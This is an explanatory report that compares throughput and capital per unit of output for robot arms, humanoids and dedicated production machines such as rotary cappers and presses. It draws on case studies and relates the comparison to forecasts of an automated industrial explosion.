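# Output per unit of capital: general-purpose robots compared with dedicated production machinery

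## What is being compared, and why it matters for growth

A manufacturer can mechanise a task with either a general-purpose robot or a dedicated machine. People can set a general-purpose robot, such as a robot arm or a humanoid, to many physical tasks by changing its program or tool. A dedicated machine, such as a stamping press or a bottle filler, carries out one operation, or one fixed sequence of operations, on one family of products. Dedicated machines usually work faster and cost more, and they lose most of their value if demand for those products disappears. Manufacturers weigh these differences when they lay out a production line, and the comparison now also bears on a debate among economists and AI forecasters about how fast an industrial base could grow if robots built and ran it.

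Bottle capping is a convenient task for comparing the two kinds of machine because both do it. The Italian manufacturer AROL sells a rotary capper, a turning carousel of heads that each tighten a cap while the bottle travels round. DirectIndustry's *Rotary screw-capping machine EURO PK* lists its speed as up to 1,500 bottles a minute, or 90,000 an hour. At a Merck plant in Guadalix, Spain, a small Fanuc robot places dispenser caps on bottles of allergy medicine. Logistics Matters' *Caps two bottles a second* (2012) gives its capability as 120 cycles a minute, or 7,200 an hour. The capper is therefore about twelve times as fast, though both figures are maxima. The comparison also favours the robot, because it only sets the dispenser cap on a bottle that already has a screw cap, and a cylinder further down the line presses the dispenser cap into place.

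The capper is faster because it has many heads. Closure Systems International's *Series 200E Capper*, a rival rotary machine, handles 50 bottles a minute per head, a rate its maker calls industry-leading. At that rate, each head spends 1.2 seconds on a bottle, and reaching 1,500 bottles a minute takes 30 heads. By comparison, *KUKA Robotics Highlighted Fast and Precise Automated Bottle Capping at Pack Expo* (2024) reports a cycle time under 0.36 seconds for a pair of SCARA robots (arms that swing in a horizontal plane and move the tool up and down) capping small spray bottles at a trade fair. RoboticsTomorrow's *KUKA Robotics Showcases Advanced Automation at Advanced Design & Manufacturing Expo 2025* (2025) says the robot is "capable of" this figure, which suggests a rating for the arm's motion and not a count of capped bottles. Even so, one head of a dedicated machine need not be quicker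 than one robot.

### Throughput, cycle time and the range between the two kinds

Throughput is the number of good units a machine produces per hour. Rated throughput is the manufacturer's stated maximum; actual throughput is what a factory gets over a shift or a year. Cycle time is the time between one finished unit and the next from the same machine or line. The AROL capper's cycle time at full speed is 0.04 seconds, although each bottle spends far longer on the carousel.

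These quantities differ in practice. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered three cables per motor on a live production line for electric motors. Its average cycle time of 159 seconds implies 22.6 motors an hour, but that average leaves out the pauses and slowdowns when workers came near. The robot completed 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, or about 21 an hour. The reported success rate of 99.4% is per operation (322 of 324). If the two failures fell on different motors, about 98% of the motors were good.

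General-purpose robots and dedicated machines are the ends of a range, with many designs in between.

A humanoid, which has arms, hands and usually legs, is the most general type because it can in principle work anywhere people do. Next is the six-axis arm, which has six joints and can bring a tool to any position within reach at almost any angle. *ROBOCYCLE* (2026) describes two arms uncapping waste bottles that had not been arranged for them, with one arm holding the bottle while the other unscrewed the cap. They succeeded 84.3% of the time, and items that needed this sort of handling took 15.6 seconds each on average. This was a research system for handling waste, so its results don't show what an arm can do on a bottling line. Arms do much better with orderly parts. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robotics contributing to human well being* describes a six-axis arm that holds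 sterile syringes under a gel-filling valve, two at a time, at up to 2,200 an hour. The thickness of the gel limits that rate, and the arm itself could move faster.

A delta robot, the type at the Merck plant, hangs from a frame and moves a small platform with three light arms. Its design sacrifices reach and strength for speed. Other machines are more specialized, and people can program them only within one kind of job. The best-known examples are the placement machines that set components on circuit boards. The program determines which part goes where, but the machine can only place parts. Pack'R's *ROBOT CAPPER*, used in bottling, is another example. It carries up to five screwing heads on a gantry, caps up to 3,300 containers an hour, and switches to a different cap when the operator selects another recipe on the screen. The fixed press is the most specialized. It drives a ram up and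 down, and a die determines the shape of its product.

More specialised machines are not always faster. The Pack'R machine is more specialised than KUKA's SCARA but has a far lower stated rate, partly because it also tightens large caps on jerry cans. Speeds also vary among dedicated machines. Rockwell Automation's *Solutions in action Bevcorp* gives speeds of up to 200 bottles a minute for stop-and-go inline bottling equipment and 800 or more for continuously turning rotary machines. Some dedicated machines can handle more than one product. AROL offers quick-change parts for different bottles and caps, but the caps must belong to one family, which AROL's *PRE-THREADED PLASTIC CAPS CAPPER* lists as sport and flat pre-threaded plastic caps.

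### Capital per unit of output

A factory choosing a machine has to consider more than speed. Mandom, a Japanese cosmetics company, used to outsource the production of 40,000 to 50,000 trial bottles a month. It now makes them on a line of robot arms, one of which supplies and tightens the caps. An AROL capping machine running at its rated speed would cap a month's worth in about half an hour and then stand idle. In *Building an Unmanned Line Using UR Robots*, a case study by the arms' maker, Universal Robots, a Mandom manager complains that the company's earlier dedicated equipment was expensive and lacked versatility. Cycle time was still the hardest problem on the new line, and the engineers had to simplify the arms' motions and rearrange the layout to reach their target.

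A fair comparison has to set output against the money tied up in equipment. The measure for this is capital per unit of output, the installed cost of the equipment divided by the good units it makes in a year:

k = P(1 + i) / (r × h × u × y)

- P is the price of the machine.
- i is the cost of installation as a share of that price. For a robot this includes the gripper, the guarding and the programming.
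- r is the rated output in units per hour.
- h is the number of hours in a year, 8,760.
- u is the utilisation, the share of those hours in which the machine is wanted and running.
- y is the share of units that are good.

Suppose, using round numbers rather than actual quotes, that a robot cell for capping costs $50,000 plus another $50,000 to install, so i is 1. It is rated at 1,000 caps an hour, runs for half the hours of the year and applies 99% of its caps correctly. It then applies about 4.34 million good caps a year with $100,000 of equipment, so k is 2.3 cents. A rotary capper with the same u and y costs $1 million plus $500,000 to install, and is rated at 60,000 caps an hour. It applies about 260 million good caps a year with $1.5 million of equipment, so k is just under 0.6 cents. The rotary capper is sixty times as fast and its installed cost is fifteen times as high, so it needs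 a quarter of the capital per cap.

That fourfold advantage depends on selling 260 million caps. If customers want only the 4.34 million that the robot can make, the rotary capper runs for 73 hours a year and its k rises to about 35 cents, fifteen times the robot's.

A k of 2.3 cents means that a factory must own 2.3 cents' worth of equipment for every cap it applies in a year. Spread over a ten-year life, the equipment costs about a quarter of a cent per cap, excluding power, repairs and labour. An accountant would care more about this cost per cap, but k matters more for growth because the equipment has to exist before the output can.

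Most machines run below their rated speed. *Servo technology amps production output* describes a mechanical capper at Zafiro that topped out at 300 caps a minute but typically ran at no more than 275. Entering 300 for r makes k too low unless the missing 8% is deducted elsewhere in the formula. The price can also mislead if it covers only the robot. At Merck, the robot cannot cap anything without three dedicated devices: a spiral conveyor that lines up the caps, a worm drive that brings each bottle into position, and a cylinder that does the pressing. Their cost belongs in P or in i. Many "robot" cells are mixtures of this kind, which is one reason to distrust comparisons based on the price of the arm alone.

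### The industrial explosion hypothesis

The industrial explosion hypothesis is that automated factories which build more automated factories would make physical output grow far faster than it does today. At present an economy can double its machines much more easily than its workforce, so a shortage of people holds output back. If AI systems and robots did all the work, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues, the remaining limit would be physical, set by how fast the existing stock of factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published as a rough research note, describes this feedback loop at length, and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues for it from data on US industry. Both arrive at a doubling time of very roughly a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree on the direction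 of the effect, concluding that full automation of production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if humans still did the research. These are all projections, because nobody has yet run an industry without human labour, let alone one that reproduces itself.

Capital per unit of output matters for growth because it determines how much an industrial base has to build to copy itself. A group of factories with $10 million of equipment that makes $5 million of new equipment a year needs two years to make as much as it started with, ignoring the extra output from equipment installed along the way. If better machinery produced the same output from $5 million of equipment, the factories would need one year.

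The mix of machines in such a base therefore matters. Forethought expects a wide array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for other machines, rather than the popular picture of humanoids building humanoids. It expects humanoids to be prominent at first because most existing equipment suits human operators. The essay *Toward deep automation* calls humanoids needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. It proposes long chains of simple devices that each make a single motion, and claims they could deliver up to a thousand times more throughput per unit of cost. If anything near that held across industry, growth estimates that assume robots doing the work of people would be far too low. However, the claim rests on assumed prices and speeds, and a large advantage at one step of production may not carry over to the whole process.

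### Three questions

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different questions as one.

Comparing throughput on the same task shows which machine is faster, without taking price into account. For a standard product made in large numbers, the dedicated machine is nearly always faster.

This report compares how much capital each type of machine needs per unit of output, taking into account price, installation, idle time and faulty units. In the worked example, the dedicated machine was sixty times faster but had only a fourfold lead in k, and when demand was small it had a fifteenfold disadvantage. A detergent company in a Universal Robots case study bought an arm to screw on caps because it was moving to smaller batches that it could change more quickly. It recovered the purchase cost within a year.

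A machine with a low k helps the whole base double sooner, but two other factors also matter. The first is the machine's share of the base's capital. On the motor line that Kim and colleagues studied, dedicated machines already wound the coils, dipped the circuit boards and welded the stators, so a faster device at the cable station would have left most of the line unchanged. The second is the build lag, the time between committing resources to a piece of capital and its first useful output. The detergent company's arm was working four hours after it arrived, whereas a new dedicated machine must first be designed, built and tested. In a base that doubles every year, an extra year's wait would cut the rotary capper's fourfold advantage in half. Robots are subject to the lag too, since somebody has to build the factories that make them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*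 finds that robot output cannot grow much above its current trend until new factories come online.

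## Why a dedicated machine works faster than a robot arm

A rotary capper can cap more bottles per minute than a robot, even though each of its heads may spend longer on a bottle than a fast SCARA arm would. Much of a dedicated machine's speed therefore comes from how engineers arrange the work, and only part from quicker motion. They divide the job among stations, shorten the strokes, keep the product moving, form whole shapes at once and deliver every part to a known place. Each measure removes some of the freedom that makes a robot general-purpose. The measures also affect capital per unit of output differently. Adding stations or heads raises output by adding equipment, whereas a shorter stroke or a die raises the output of each piece of equipment.

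### Dividing the work

If a product needs n motions of t seconds each, one arm making them in turn finishes a unit every n × t seconds. A chain of n stations, each making one motion and passing the product on, finishes a unit every t seconds. With 20 motions of one second each, the arm makes 180 units an hour and the chain makes 3,600. Each unit still takes 20 seconds to get through the chain, but the chain works on 20 units at once.

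Twenty arms that each made the whole product would also turn out 3,600 an hour, so dividing the work does not by itself raise output per device. Dividing the work helps because a station that makes only one motion needs no wrist, spare reach or way to change tools, so it can be cheap and fast. *Toward deep automation* claims a thousandfold advantage for such chains, assuming that a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. Most of that advantage therefore comes from the assumed price. The essay acknowledges that designing so many special devices and making their components can be a costly bottleneck, but expects AI to ease it.

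The chain can run only as fast as its slowest station. If 19 of the 20 motions take one second each and the last takes five, the chain finishes a unit every five seconds, and the other 19 stations are idle for four of those seconds. One robot arm doing all 20 motions would need 24 seconds per unit, so the 20 stations are less than five times as fast. Engineers shorten the delay by splitting the slow operation or by installing several copies of the slow station.

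Metalworking plants have long used machines that work on several parts at once or perform several operations at once. JPRS's *Survey of Soviet Heavy Industry (2)* (1960), a US government translation of Soviet press articles, describes a line for car exhaust manifolds that milled each part, reamed an opening and bored six holes in about a minute, with two parts in work at a time. It also describes a machine tool with 16 power heads that could perform different operations simultaneously.

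In exchange for its speed, a dedicated machine can only handle units that need the same motions in the same order. Adding a motion means adding a station, whereas a robot would need only a longer program. A long chain of stations also has more places where a fault can stop it.

### Short strokes and small moving masses

Any motion that starts and ends at rest has a least possible time. Take a tool that must travel a distance d and can speed up or brake at no more than a. The quickest method is to accelerate as hard as possible for the first half of the distance and brake as hard as possible for the second half. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, work through the general problem step by step. A double integrator is control theorists' name for the simplest moving mass, one whose acceleration the controller sets directly. For a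 move from rest to rest, each half of the distance takes half of the time t, so

d/2 = ½ × a × (t/2)²

and therefore

t = 2√(d/a)

ABB's IRB 1200, a six-axis arm that weighs 52 kg and carries up to 7 kg, has a maximum acceleration of 35 metres per second squared at the tool, according to its datasheet. At that rate, a 500 mm movement takes at least 0.24 seconds. A dedicated machine can instead use a cam, a shaped wheel that pushes a small slider in and out once per turn. If the slider travels 5 mm at the same acceleration, it needs 0.024 seconds. The time is only ten times shorter for a distance a hundred times shorter because the minimum time is proportional to the square root of the distance. A light slider can also usually accelerate harder than an arm. At ten times the acceleration, the stroke would take 0.0076 seconds, about 32 times less than the arm's movement.

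The arm's time of 0.24 seconds is an underestimate, because no arm reaches its peak acceleration instantly. ABB says the arm takes 0.06 seconds to go from rest to 1 metre per second, an average acceleration of about 17 metres per second squared. At that rate, the 500 mm movement takes 0.35 seconds.

Top speed hardly matters over such short distances. The data sheet for an older and smaller arm, ABB's *IRB 120* (2009), lists a maximum speed of 6.2 metres per second and an acceleration of 28 metres per second squared, so the arm would need a straight run of 1.37 metres to reach top speed and stop again. Its reach is 0.58 metres, so even a move across its whole working area is too short.

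Making a robot arm faster with stronger motors is expensive. Halving the time for a given distance takes four times the acceleration, and so four times the force and eight times the peak power. In an ordinary robot arm, the joints are connected in series, so the motors near the base have to move the links and motors further out. A stronger motor at the elbow therefore adds to the load on the shoulder motor. In a cam-driven machine, by contrast, the motor is mounted on the frame and moves only a small slider.

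However, the cam's shape fixes its stroke, so changing the stroke requires machining a new cam. Something else also has to bring each product within 5 mm of the tool.

### Working on the product while it travels

Moving the product between stations can take longer than the work itself. Suppose the stations are 100 mm apart and the product is an open bottle that spills if it accelerates at more than 10 metres per second squared. Moving the bottle one station takes at least 0.2 seconds, about eight times as long as the 0.024-second cam stroke, so a line that stopped at every station would spend most of its cycle starting and stopping bottles.

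A rotary machine such as the capper avoids the stops because its tools travel with the product. Each head finishes one bottle per turn, so that

output per minute = heads × turns per minute

A wheel with 30 heads has to turn 50 times a minute, or once every 1.2 seconds, to cap 1,500 bottles a minute. If a bottle rides for three quarters of the circle, its head has 0.9 seconds to tighten the cap. If a new cap took twice as long to tighten, a wheel with 60 heads turning 25 times a minute would give the same output without any part having to move faster.

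The Soviet engineer Lev Koshkin built whole production lines on this principle. In his rotary lines, every operation has its own working rotor, a drum with tools around its rim. Transport rotors pass the parts from one working rotor to the next, and a common drive keeps all the rotors in step. If pressing takes one second and heating takes ten, the heating rotor needs ten times as many positions. According to an article in the JPRS collection, the maximum output of these lines is 120 to 240 parts a minute, however long any single operation takes. Even at 240 parts a minute, parts spaced 100 mm apart move at only 0.4 metres per second, about the speed of a slow walk.

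One of Koshkin's supporters, a designer, projected that a single line for battery lids would free twenty 100-ton presses, 15 machine tools and about 200 workers. Nobody had yet built that line, but the principle did reach production. Net-Film's catalogue entry for the promotional film *Rotary conveyor line* (1985) describes a line that made plastic battery caps, with tools around the rotor's circumference that set the fittings and poured in the thermoplastic.

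The Soviet machine-tool research institute ENIMS was sceptical of rotary machines. An article setting out its position argued that engineers had used them for over 30 years, and that machining several parts at once also raises output on machines that do not rotate. It also said that rotary machines suit only very large production runs, and that mass production made up just a fifth of machine building. Supporters had already proposed reaching the necessary volume by combining the work of several plants. Plants in five cities were making identical copper-fibre gaskets, and planners could move all of that work to one rotary line.

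ENIMS was right that the speed comes from many tools working at once, and the buyer pays for every one of them. The machine saves capital because its tools share parts such as a frame, a drive and a feeder, and because each tool is much simpler than a robot. Multiplying heads by turns gives the maximum output, because it ignores stoppages. In *Productivity rate of rotor-type automated lines and optimization of their structure*, Usubamatov, Abdulmuin and colleagues (2008) object that the usual calculations for rotary lines do not reflect reliable technical parameters, and propose a new method.

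### Forming a whole shape in one stroke

Koshkin's supporters thought rotary lines worked best for processes that treat a whole surface or volume at once, such as pressing, casting, plating and annealing. They ranked milling, drilling and polishing lower because in these processes a tool moves continuously along the part.

The time to trace a shape is the length of the path divided by the speed of the tool. A cutter that follows a one-metre outline at 50 mm a second takes 20 seconds. A die already has the shape of the outline, and a press can drive it through the sheet in well under a second. If a designer adds notches that double the length of the outline, the cutter takes 40 seconds and the press still makes one stroke. Doubling every dimension of a part also doubles the time to trace its outline. With the same tool, covering its surface takes four times as long and filling its volume takes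 eight times as long.

Cutting a whole outline from sheet metal in one stroke takes a great deal of force. The press has to supply roughly the length of the outline times the thickness of the sheet times the metal's resistance to shearing. For a one-metre outline in steel 1 mm thick, with a typical resistance of 300 megapascals, that is 300,000 newtons, the weight of about 30 tonnes. ABB's arm can carry 7 kg, which weighs about 70 newtons. An arm has to trace the outline because it can only push lightly at one point, and adding more arms would not change this. The die therefore gives a dedicated machine a more fundamental advantage than a row of extra heads does.

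A press needs a heavy frame and a separate die for each shape, and its precision is limited. The ENIMS article noted that, despite improvements in pressing and casting, cutting was still the main way to give machine parts their final form, accurate dimensions and surface finish. This is still true of many precision parts, so a blank that a press makes in a second may then need minutes on a milling machine.

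### Parts that arrive in a known position

A robot handling parts in unknown positions, like the arms that uncapped waste bottles in *ROBOCYCLE*, has to find each part, choose a grip, approach it and often turn it round. Turning a part takes extra time even when its position is known exactly. According to its data sheet, ABB's *IRB 120* takes 0.58 seconds for a standard cycle of picking up and moving a 1 kg load, and 0.92 seconds, or 59% longer, if the wrist also turns the load through 180 degrees. On a faster version of the arm, the turn increases the time by about a third, from 0.52 to 0.69 seconds.

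Dedicated lines orient parts mechanically before they reach the machine. A common device is a vibrating bowl that shakes parts up a narrow track, shaped so that any part lying the wrong way falls back into the bowl. In *Automatic Rotary Line* (2023), a Russian patent for a machine that assembles pyrotechnic products, vibrating bins supply the housings and components, and three conveyors with guides bring the components to the rotor. The sensors on the conveyors only have to detect whether a component is present.

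Each kind of part needs its own feeder, and the part must survive the shaking without tangling with its neighbours. A small change in its shape can make it jam. Feeders add speed through a machine's surroundings, so a robot benefits from them too, as the one at Merck does. But a robot cell that depends on feeders for particular parts loses some of its flexibility.

*Toward deep automation* proposes that engineers design products, machines and surroundings together. It argues that humanoids may keep a role where people live and work, because many tasks there require improvisation and nobody can arrange every object in advance.

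### The ribbon machine

Corning Glass Works' ribbon machine, which made the glass bulbs for electric lamps, combined all of this in one piece of equipment. Glassblowers made the early bulbs by hand. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' page *Corning Ribbon Machine*, the best team of the 1890s made two bulbs a minute. William Woods conceived the ribbon machine and designed it with David Gray. Corning introduced it in 1926 and installed the first one at its plant in Wellsboro, Pennsylvania.

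A tank at one end of the machine feeds it a continuous stream of molten glass, which becomes a moving ribbon. The ribbon rides on a chain of plates with holes. Glass sags through each hole into a mould below, and a jet of air from a blowhead above expands it to fill the mould. The plates, moulds and blowheads form chains that run at the same speed as the ribbon, so the glass never stops.

The air shapes the whole bulb at once, whereas a glassblower would have shaped it gradually. Sagging and blowing happen at different points along the ribbon, on many bulbs at the same time. The moulds and blowheads travel beside the glass, so they need only short movements. The ribbon holds each bulb in place, so no gripper has to locate it. If forming a bulb took three seconds, a machine making 2,000 a minute would have 100 bulbs in progress at any moment.

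Writers often quote a rate of 2,000 pieces a minute, which ASME attributes to the 1926 machine. Corning Museum of Glass' *Ribbon machine* gives 300 to 2,000 pieces a minute, depending on the product, for a machine built in 1998 that ran 24 hours a day. It is therefore safer to treat 2,000 a minute as the rate the design eventually reached than as its speed in the first year. The 1998 machine was 150 to 1,000 times as fast as the best hand team.

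The museum also says that earlier bulb-making machines peaked at about 48 an hour. This conflicts with a hand team making 120 an hour, so it is a poor baseline. MIT Technology Review reports that modern ribbon machines make more than 2 billion glass shells a year. That must be the output of more than one machine, since one running nonstop at 2,000 a minute would make about 1.05 billion a year. The magazine adds that 15 machines could supply the world with regular-size incandescent bulbs.

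Corning also adapted the design to make Christmas ornaments. According to The Henry Ford's *From Light Bulbs to Christmas Baubles* (2013), a retrofitted ribbon machine at Wellsboro was making 1,000 glass ornaments a minute by the 1950s. Like a light bulb, an ornament is a thin bubble of blown glass, so the second use stayed within the same family of products.

### Arms designed for speed

Some robots narrow the gap by moving less mass. A delta robot's motors sit on its fixed frame, so only the light links and the platform move. The Parallel Mechanisms Information Center reports accelerations of up to 12 g in industry and 50 g in experiments, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.8 metres per second squared. EPFL's *The Delta robot* (2011) describes a later version, shown at a packaging fair, that exceeded 15 g and handled packets of sweets at more than 200 operations a minute.

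The time needed to move a given distance falls only with the square root of acceleration. An acceleration of 15 g is about four times that of ABB's six-axis arm, so it roughly halves the time, from 0.19 to 0.09 seconds for 300 mm. At 200 operations a minute, each operation takes 0.3 seconds. Moving 300 mm out and back at 15 g takes at least 0.18 seconds, which leaves 0.12 seconds for lifting, lowering and gripping. Even the experimental 50 g would make a movement less than four times as fast as the six-axis arm's.

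The Parallel Mechanisms Information Center recommends delta robots for objects of 10 grams to 1 kg, and Clemson University's *Delta Robots and their Applications to Manufacturing* notes their limited vertical travel. Their light links also bend. *An integrated engineering approach for the preliminary design and synthesis* (Pandolfi, Bilancia and Pellicciari, 2025) presents a method for designing a delta robot around a user's requirements, which includes simulating the flexing of the links and the play in the ball joints before settling on a design. A robot sized this way for one range of loads and distances is already partway to being a dedicated machine.

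A SCARA arm swings in a horizontal plane, so its bearings carry its weight and its motors only have to push it sideways. This design makes the arm faster and stiffer, but it cannot tilt its tool.

A delta or SCARA robot with one gripper still handles one item or one small group at a time, stops to pick it up and put it down, and cannot exert the force of a press. But it is programmable, so a factory can move the pick-up point or change the order of work without machining a new part.

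### When the process sets the pace

Some operations take as long as the material requires. Paint has to dry, resin has to harden, and a casting has to cool before it leaves the mould. The time heat takes to travel through a material grows with the square of the thickness, so a wall twice as thick takes about four times as long to cool. Suppose a station spends 57 seconds curing a part and 3 seconds loading and unloading it. A device that handled the part ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from 60 to 57.3 seconds and raise output by about 5%.

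A factory can still make more parts per hour by curing more of them at once. The number of places it needs is the output rate multiplied by the process time. At 200 parts a minute, 30 seconds of cooling requires 100 moulds, and a ten-minute cure requires 2,000 places. Longer operations therefore needed more equipment on Koshkin's lines, even if they did not reduce output. *Rotor-Conveyer Transfer Line for Manufacture of Predominantly Cast Models*, a patent by Kasprevich, Kokoshko and colleagues, describes a line for this kind of work, including cooling in moulds and heat treatment. Rotor-conveyor lines carry their tools on a long loop, which has room for many more of them than the rim of a wheel.

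A line of robots with the same output would need the same 100 moulds. Where most of the money goes into moulds, ovens or tanks, choosing between robots and dedicated handling makes little difference to capital per unit of output. Thinner walls or a quicker-setting resin would speed up both kinds of line equally. A dedicated machine that filled syringes with thick gel through the same valve would also have to wait as long as the robot arm does.

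## Measured output of machines, arms and humanoids

The fastest dedicated machines produce from tens of thousands to about a million units an hour. Fast robot arms reach several thousand, and humanoids have so far reached a little over a thousand. These ranges exaggerate the gap, because one unit may be a headache tablet and another an electric motor with three soldered cables. When both can do a task, a dedicated machine is more often ten or twenty times as fast as a good robot.

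### Machines and robot arms

The size of the product affects these rates as much as the type of machine. A small high-speed stamping press punches connector pins and similar parts from a metal strip at around a thousand strokes a minute. Presses for car bodies are far slower. BMW Group's *From press shop to validation* says the Munich plant's press shop turns more than 30,000 blanks (flat pieces of sheet metal) a day into body parts. Averaged over 24 hours, that is more than 1,250 an hour for the whole shop.

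The table converts all rates to units per hour and marks which are rated and which are actual. "Typical" means a round figure for a fast machine of that class, based on general engineering knowledge rather than a particular data sheet. Individual models can differ from it by a factor of two or more.

| Machine | One unit | Units per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet press | one tablet | up to about 1,000,000 | typical |
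| Can filler | one filled can | about 120,000 | typical |
| Ribbon machine, Corning | one piece of blown glass | 18,000 to 120,000 | museum's figure, varies by product |
| Surface-mount component placer | one component on a circuit board | about 100,000 | typical |
| Rotary capper, AROL | one capped bottle | 90,000 | rated |
| High-speed stamping press | one stroke | about 60,000 | typical |
| Rotary bottling machine, Bevcorp | one bottle | 48,000 or more | rated |
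| Cold header | one screw blank, before threading | about 18,000 | typical |
| Mechanical capper, Zafiro | one cap | 18,000 rated, 16,500 actual | both |
| Parcel sorter | one parcel sent to its chute | 10,000 to 20,000 | typical |
| Delta robot | one operation on packets of sweets | 12,000 | trade-fair demonstration |
| Pair of SCARA robots, KUKA | one capped spray bottle | about 10,000 | rated |
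| Delta robot, Merck plant | one dispenser cap placed | 7,200 | rated |
| Six-axis arm, ABB IRB 120 | one 1 kg load picked up and moved | 6,200 | rated |
| Gantry capper, Pack'R | one screwed cap | 3,300 | rated |
| Six-axis arm filling syringes | one syringe | 2,200 | rated |
| Car-body press shop, BMW Munich | one body part | 1,250 for the whole shop | actual, averaged over 24 hours |
| Two-armed soldering cell, Neuromeka | one motor with three cables | 21 | actual |

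Some of these units are only part of a job. A cold header squeezes a head onto a short piece of wire, and another machine then rolls the thread. One stroke of a stamping press can make several small parts if the die has room for them, or complete only one step of a part that needs several strokes.

Ratings for robot arms usually cover a single motion and leave out the rest of the job. ABB's test cycle moves a 1 kg load over a short path and includes no time for finding a part or waiting for the next one. The arm that fills syringes takes 3.3 seconds per cycle, compared with 0.58 seconds in ABB's test, mostly because the gel is thick.

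The soldering cell produced about 92% of its nominal output, and the Zafiro capper typically did no better. These figures exclude the hours when a machine has no work or is under repair.

### Humanoids sorting parcels

In May 2026 the Californian company Figure livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoids sorting packages at its own facility. According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, each robot had to find the barcode, pick up the package and place it barcode-down on a belt. Figure extended the planned eight-hour shift to 200 hours, during which the robots handled 249,560 packages, or 1,248 an hour (one every 2.9 seconds).

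The pace of Figure’s package-sorting robots hardly changed during the run. Ticong (2026), in *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, reported 22,000 packages after about 17 hours, or roughly 1,290 an hour. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* implies an average of 1,250 an hour over 64 hours.

However, 1,248 packages an hour is the output of one place at the belt, not of one robot. A battery lasts about four hours, so three robots took turns, according to heise. The output per robot owned was therefore 416 packages an hour. techAU names four robots, which would lower it to 312. Capital per unit of output depends on these smaller numbers because a buyer also has to pay for the robots that are charging. The ratio may improve. *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, in Automotive Logistics, describes two Figure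 03 robots covering one job, each working four to five hours per charge. At the same pace, that would be 624 packages an hour per robot.

The test was also easier than a shift in a real parcel centre, because the belt carried the packages back to the chute and the robots handled the same stock repeatedly. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures. He evidently meant breakdowns, since the robots sometimes misjudged a grip, dropped a package or put one down wrongly. Neither heise nor techAU gives the number of errors, so it is unclear how many of the 249,560 count as good units.

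During the broadcast, an intern named Aime competed with the robots for ten hours. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) quotes Adcock's post, which gives the final scores as 12,924 packages for Aime and 12,732 for the robots, a difference of 1.5%. Adcock gave the averages as 2.79 and 2.83 seconds per package.

Those averages understate how fast Aime was, because his 2.79 seconds per package comes from dividing the full ten hours, including breaks, by 12,924 packages. *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (ProPakistani, 2026) reports that he took the meal and rest breaks that California law gives workers, and that the robot overtook him around the fifth hour, after a bathroom break. If his breaks added up to an hour, he sorted a package every 2.5 seconds while working, about 13% faster than the robots. But he ended the day with blisters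 and a sore forearm, and probably could not have kept up that pace all week. This suggests that the robots matched a person's output over a shift on one simple, repetitive task.

In Guangzhou, humanoids made by the Beijing company Robotera turn parcels label side up and put them into the right slots. The company says they are more than 85% as efficient as a worker and can handle at most 1,200 parcels an hour, according to the Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026). That maximum is slightly below Figure's average over 200 hours, but the Guangzhou robots are handling real post.

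### Humanoids in car plants and warehouses

Figure's earlier model, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres, and six-axis arms then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group gives the same totals, although the two partners may well have taken them from the same logs.

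These totals work out at 72 parts an hour. Figure 02 loaded three parts per cycle, so its cycles averaged 150 seconds. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, which is equivalent to 129 parts an hour. Figure 02 therefore averaged 56% of the required rate.

That shortfall may reflect the pace of the production line rather than the robot's speed. The 1,250 hours may include time spent waiting for the fixture, and the robot contributed to just over 30,000 cars, or about one per cycle. Figure also lists a success rate above 99% per shift and zero human interventions as goals, but does not say how close the robot came to either. It names the forearm as the part that failed most often. Walking also took up some of each cycle, with the robot averaging about 40 steps (1.2 million steps over 30,000 cycles).

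Figure 02 loaded as many parts in its entire deployment as the Munich press shop forms in three days. Loading and forming are different jobs, but a car plant needs both, and the comparison gives an idea of how little material one humanoid moves relative to the plant.

BMW is now testing Figure 03 at Spartanburg on a harder task. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW has given no rate for this work, but Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans", as Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports. BMW also planned to pilot AEON, a humanoid on wheels, in battery assembly and component manufacturing in Leipzig in summer 2026.

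Digit, a two-legged humanoid from Agility Robotics, carries totes (reusable storage boxes) at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It lifts them off small mobile robots, loads them onto conveyors and stacks them. Agility Robotics announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* that the robot had passed 100,000 totes, which Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November 2025. Agility Robotics and GXO signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024 (Robotics 24/7, *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement*, 2024).

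There are about 370 weekdays between those dates, so the robots moved about 270 totes per weekday. If they worked eight hours a day, that is 34 an hour, or one every 106 seconds. This average covers all the robots on site, however many there were, and includes any days when none were running. It therefore measures how much work the deployment did and is only weak evidence of how fast Digit can move.

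Agility's other figures are not enough to settle the question. KultureGeek's *Digit* also puts the total at more than 100,000 totes since 2024, and reports that Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. Dividing the totes by the hours would give a misleadingly low rate, because the hours include work for other customers. GXO plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027, but according to KultureGeek, Agility has not said how many robots will work there or what productivity gain it expects.

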